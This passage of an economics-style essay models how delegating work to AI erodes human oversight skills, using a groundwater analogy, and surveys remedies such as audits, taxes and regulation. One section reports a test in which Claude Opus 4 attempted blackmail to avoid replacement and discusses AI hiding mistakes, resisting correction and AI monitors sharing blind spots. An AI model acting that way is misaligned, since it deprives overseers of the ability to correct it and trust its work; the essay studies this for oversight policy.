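An organisation that delegates work to AI may lose some of its own skill, whereas pumping in the earlier model didn't make a farmer worse at farming. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI degrades the abilities people need to oversee it.

Let w be the amount of work an organisation delegates, and d the cost of its own lost skill for each unit. The other terms work as before, so k is what each unit costs every one of the n organisations:

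earnings = aw − bw²/2 − dw − k × (total delegated by all n organisations)

deciding alone: w = (a − d − k) / b

deciding together: w = (a − d − nk) / b

The table uses the same figures as before, with a = $100, b = $1 and n = 100.

| Private loss (d) | Cost to each organisation of any unit delegated (k) | Units each, alone | Units each, together | Earnings each, alone | Earnings each, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
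| $0 | $0.50 | 99.5 | 50 | $25 | $1,250 |
| $30 | $0.50 | 69.5 | 20 | −$1,025 | $200 |
| $30 | $0.05 | 69.95 | 65 | $2,100 | $2,112 |

An organisation delegates 69.5 units instead of 99.5 when it knows it will lose skill. It does this to protect its own staff's skills, which gives it no reason to protect those of other organisations' staff. The best joint amount also falls by 30 units, so the gap between the individual and joint amounts stays at 49.5 units and each organisation still loses $1,225 by deciding alone.

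If the private loss is $30, the organisations end up worse off than if none had delegated anything. Stopping alone would not help an organisation, because the other 99 would still impose costs of about $3,440 on it.

Studies of doctors who lose skill after using AI measure d, so even a conclusive study would not show that oversight is a common-pool resource. A hospital that discovers such a loss can deal with it alone, for instance by scheduling some examinations without AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls for deliberate spending on the skills of people who oversee AI. When the loss is private, an employer that knows about it has its own reasons to spend that money.

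### Nobody has measured k

The case for collective rules depends on the size of k, which nobody has measured for any profession. If k is 50 cents, the organisations badly need an agreement, but if it is 5 cents, an agreement would raise their earnings by only about 0.6 percent, which might not pay for the inspectors.

A few figures cover parts of it. Lovett cites a survey in which 40 percent of full-time employees had received flawed AI-generated content in the past month and spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. If the content came from a colleague, though, their employer bore the cost, so it belongs in d. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined the material that people attach to bug reports so that others can reproduce the bug. Maintainers of open-source software rejected 23.5 percent of this material when AI had generated it and 5.1 percent otherwise. The study also found that AI's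 bug findings are becoming more useful, so the maintainers get something in return. Neither figure measures the loss of future experts.

There are also reasons to think k is small. Employers have never paid the whole cost of training. In the model from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), newcomers pay part of it by accepting lower wages to work beside a skilled expert. But this bargain breaks down if AI lets experts manage without newcomers.

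Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use nearly the same algebra for a different shared cost. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them. If each automated task destroys ℓ dollars of sales and there are N firms, a firm deciding alone counts only its own share, ℓ/N. With their figures, which are also assumptions, firms in a competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. That would be a second reason for too much delegation, but it has nothing to do with oversight.

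A constant k also leaves out tipping points. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people whose effort to learn both solves their own problem and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone uses. Good AI advice solves the problem for them, so they make less effort and add less. General knowledge then shrinks, which makes learning less worthwhile, and people cut their effort again. If the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears in the long run. A little too much delegation could then do great damage, as a little too much pumping can when it lets seawater into an aquifer.

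*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their needs. Doctors have to train however good AI is, so they are less likely to reach the tipping point than programmers, who mostly don't have to.

### No water table to read

Two farmers who distrust each other can measure the same well with the same tape and agree on the water level, but oversight of AI has no comparable unit of measurement. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI research alone, because no single one is enough. They also distinguish the ability to oversee from the amount of oversight needed. People can fall behind without losing any skill, because AI produces more for them to check.

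The best reply is that groundwater managers also work with poor numbers. In Punjab and Haryana, the official estimate of overdraft is about three times the figure from well records, yet both show the aquifer losing water. Repeating rough tests could reveal a trend in oversight too, but only after many years. Lovett suggests planting errors in AI output and recording how many professionals catch them, by level of experience, though this is so far only a proposal.

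### A few suppliers instead of a million wells

Punjab alone has about 1.4 million tubewells, while a handful of companies supply the most capable AI systems. One rule for those companies could reach most of the people who delegate. It might, for example, require an AI product for trainee doctors to ask for the trainee's own diagnosis before giving one. A trial that Lovett cites suggests that this kind of design can work. Doctors who had to engage actively with the AI's reasoning kept their diagnostic performance or improved it. (Models that anyone can download would be harder to reach.)

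Punjab's government could limit groundwater pumping through the farm electricity supply, which it controls, but it keeps the electricity free to please voters. AI companies also have a central point of control, and they have a similar reason not to use it, because they earn more when their customers delegate more to AI.

They also delegate a great deal themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic reported its AI system Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it.

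### Years instead of decades

Kansas had 45 years to use its powers over pumping in the southwest before the legislature required action. People are delegating work to AI much faster. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations of AI models earlier, but said they now have to ask another copy of the AI to read it. That is one person's account, but a government that needed decades to act would be too late.

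Fast change is easier to notice than a water table falling by half a metre a year. cURL and the STOC conference both changed their rules soon after they began receiving large amounts of AI-generated work. A shortage of experts would come with much less warning. Lovett estimates that if employers began cutting junior jobs in 2023, the effect on the supply of experienced workers would not appear until sometime between 2030 and 2045.

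### Systems that can influence their overseers

Unlike groundwater, an AI system might hide its mistakes or try to stop people from correcting it. Catalini and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic in which an older model, Claude Opus 4, worked in a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced. It attempted blackmail in 84 to 96 percent of runs. The testers had deliberately left it no other way to avoid replacement, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but the test shows that a model can try to prevent its own replacement.

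One reply is that oversight could weaken without any such behaviour, and that water managers already deal with cheating, such as farmers tampering with meters. AI oversight differs in that organisations increasingly use AI to do the checking, as if the pump were also the meter. Catalini and colleagues warn that because the AI doing the work and the AI checking it can share blind spots, more work would count as checked while its quality fell.

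Limits on delegation would not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company test its safeguards directly by telling an AI system to sabotage the company's research in a controlled setting and counting how many attempts the safeguards catch.

### Taking the work back

The comparison makes delegating work to AI look more dangerous than it is in one respect, at least while today's experts are still working. Nobody can refill a fossil aquifer, but a company can quickly take work back from AI if it still employs people who know how to do it.

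Lovett makes the opposite point, that natural resources recover when people stop taking them but expertise does not. Rain refills many aquifers, while new experts need years of suitable work and someone to teach them. Both points are right at different times, because a loss of expertise is easy to reverse while the experts remain but slow and hard to reverse after they retire.

Old computer systems are an example of the stage at which lost knowledge is expensive but still possible to recover. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) notes that US federal agencies still run essential systems in languages such as COBOL and are short of people who know them. But a programmer can learn COBOL from a manual. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) raises the possibility that people could never recover some other kinds of knowledge, particularly physical skills and unwritten know-how.

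### Tools that add to the stock

Better AI may improve oversight, whereas pumping never refills an aquifer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can free researchers' time for checking and that it keeps detailed records of its work. Companies can also monitor AI continuously, which human employees would not accept. If one organisation's use of AI leads to better checking tools for everyone, k could even be negative, and organisations deciding alone would then delegate too little.

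AI might also train people. Catalini and colleagues expect realistic simulations to replace some of the practice that junior staff used to get from routine work. The Brookings commentator accepts that AI could be an excellent tutor but sees students using it mainly to get answers.

More reliable AI can also make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people who oversee it, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose each check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's effort, and her employer pays her only for errors she finds. If one output in ten is wrong, she needs $50 per error to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, she needs $5,000. An employer that would lose less than that from an error has no reason to pay her, even if the error would cost other people much more.

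### Meters and audits

Metering is the easiest groundwater remedy to copy, and AI companies have started to do so. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work AI does for them and how often people step in. Neither company measures whether its staff understand the work, which is like metering some pumps but having no observation wells to track the water level. Neither has said what figure would make it slow down. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

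The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would work like observation wells. Independent auditors would study an experiment or a change to an AI system, then call in the people responsible at short notice to explain the work without AI's help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that part until somebody could. Teams that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything.

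If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5 percent of it, the same chance takes 90 audits. A team can pass even if only one person understands each part, so a team that passes may fail after one resignation. The auditors also need to be as expert as the people they question, and would have to come from the same limited supply of experts.

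### Limits that users propose and a state that steps in

The farmers in Sheridan 6 proposed their own limits and the state made them binding. Open-source projects have taken only the first of these steps, by setting their own limits. Besides cURL, some projects now accept contributions only by invitation. Each project can protect its own reviewers' time this way, but it can't make employers train more programmers.

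Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that no voluntary agreement among firms would hold, because each firm gains by automating more, whatever the others do. The pumpers around Los Angeles overcame the same temptation with an agreement that took effect only once most rights holders had signed, and with a court to enforce the limits. AI companies could agree to audits on similar terms, but they would need an outside body to enforce them.

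The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that overseers must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But Article 14 deals with each system separately, so a company could comply for every system it uses and still train nobody. Kansas officials also judged well permits one at a time, and ended up granting rights to far more water than the aquifer receives.

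A state could step in as Kansas and California did only if some body had a duty to monitor a whole profession's supply of experts. Licensing bodies for doctors or nuclear operators could do this, but Lovett thinks software and financial analysis are more at risk, and their professional associations are weaker. Another proposal in Bodkin and colleagues' survey is for governments to require AI companies to submit to state-licensed private regulators. These regulators could enforce rules, but somebody would still have to tell them to protect expertise.

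### Paying for restraint, or charging for the next task

Punjab's utility pays some farmers for electricity they don't use. Lovett suggests a similar approach for training, with subsidies or tax credits for firms that keep training newcomers. In the earlier hiring example, a grant of slightly more than $40,000 would make training the beginner worthwhile for the company. But if companies would have hired half of the subsidised beginners anyway, the state would spend about $80,000 for each additional beginner hired. Gujarat's electricity payments had the same problem of where to set the threshold.

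Many AI subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, so another task costs the user nothing until she reaches a usage limit. Punjab's farmers once paid for rationed electricity in much the same way. If providers charged for each task, extra tasks would no longer be free, but a price that covered only the cost of running the AI would still leave out k. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm it does to other firms. They reject a tax on profits because it would not change the gain from automating one more task.

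Acemoglu and colleagues would limit how accurate AI advice can be. The MIT Stone Center describes their plan as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let shared knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. An aquifer manager might similarly stop all pumping until the water rose and then set a limit. But farmers can often manage with less water, while a patient might die if their doctor received deliberately worse advice. The plan comes from a theoretical model, and justifying it would take strong evidence of an approaching collapse.

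A correctly set tax does less damage than that. In the model with a private loss of $30 and k at 50 cents, a tax of $49.50 a unit would bring each organisation down from 69.5 units to the best joint amount of 20, and the organisations could share the revenue. If k were really 5 cents, the right tax would be $4.95. Charging $49.50 by mistake would then be worse than having no tax, because each organisation's earnings would fall from $2,100 without a tax to about $1,120, even after it got back its share of the revenue.
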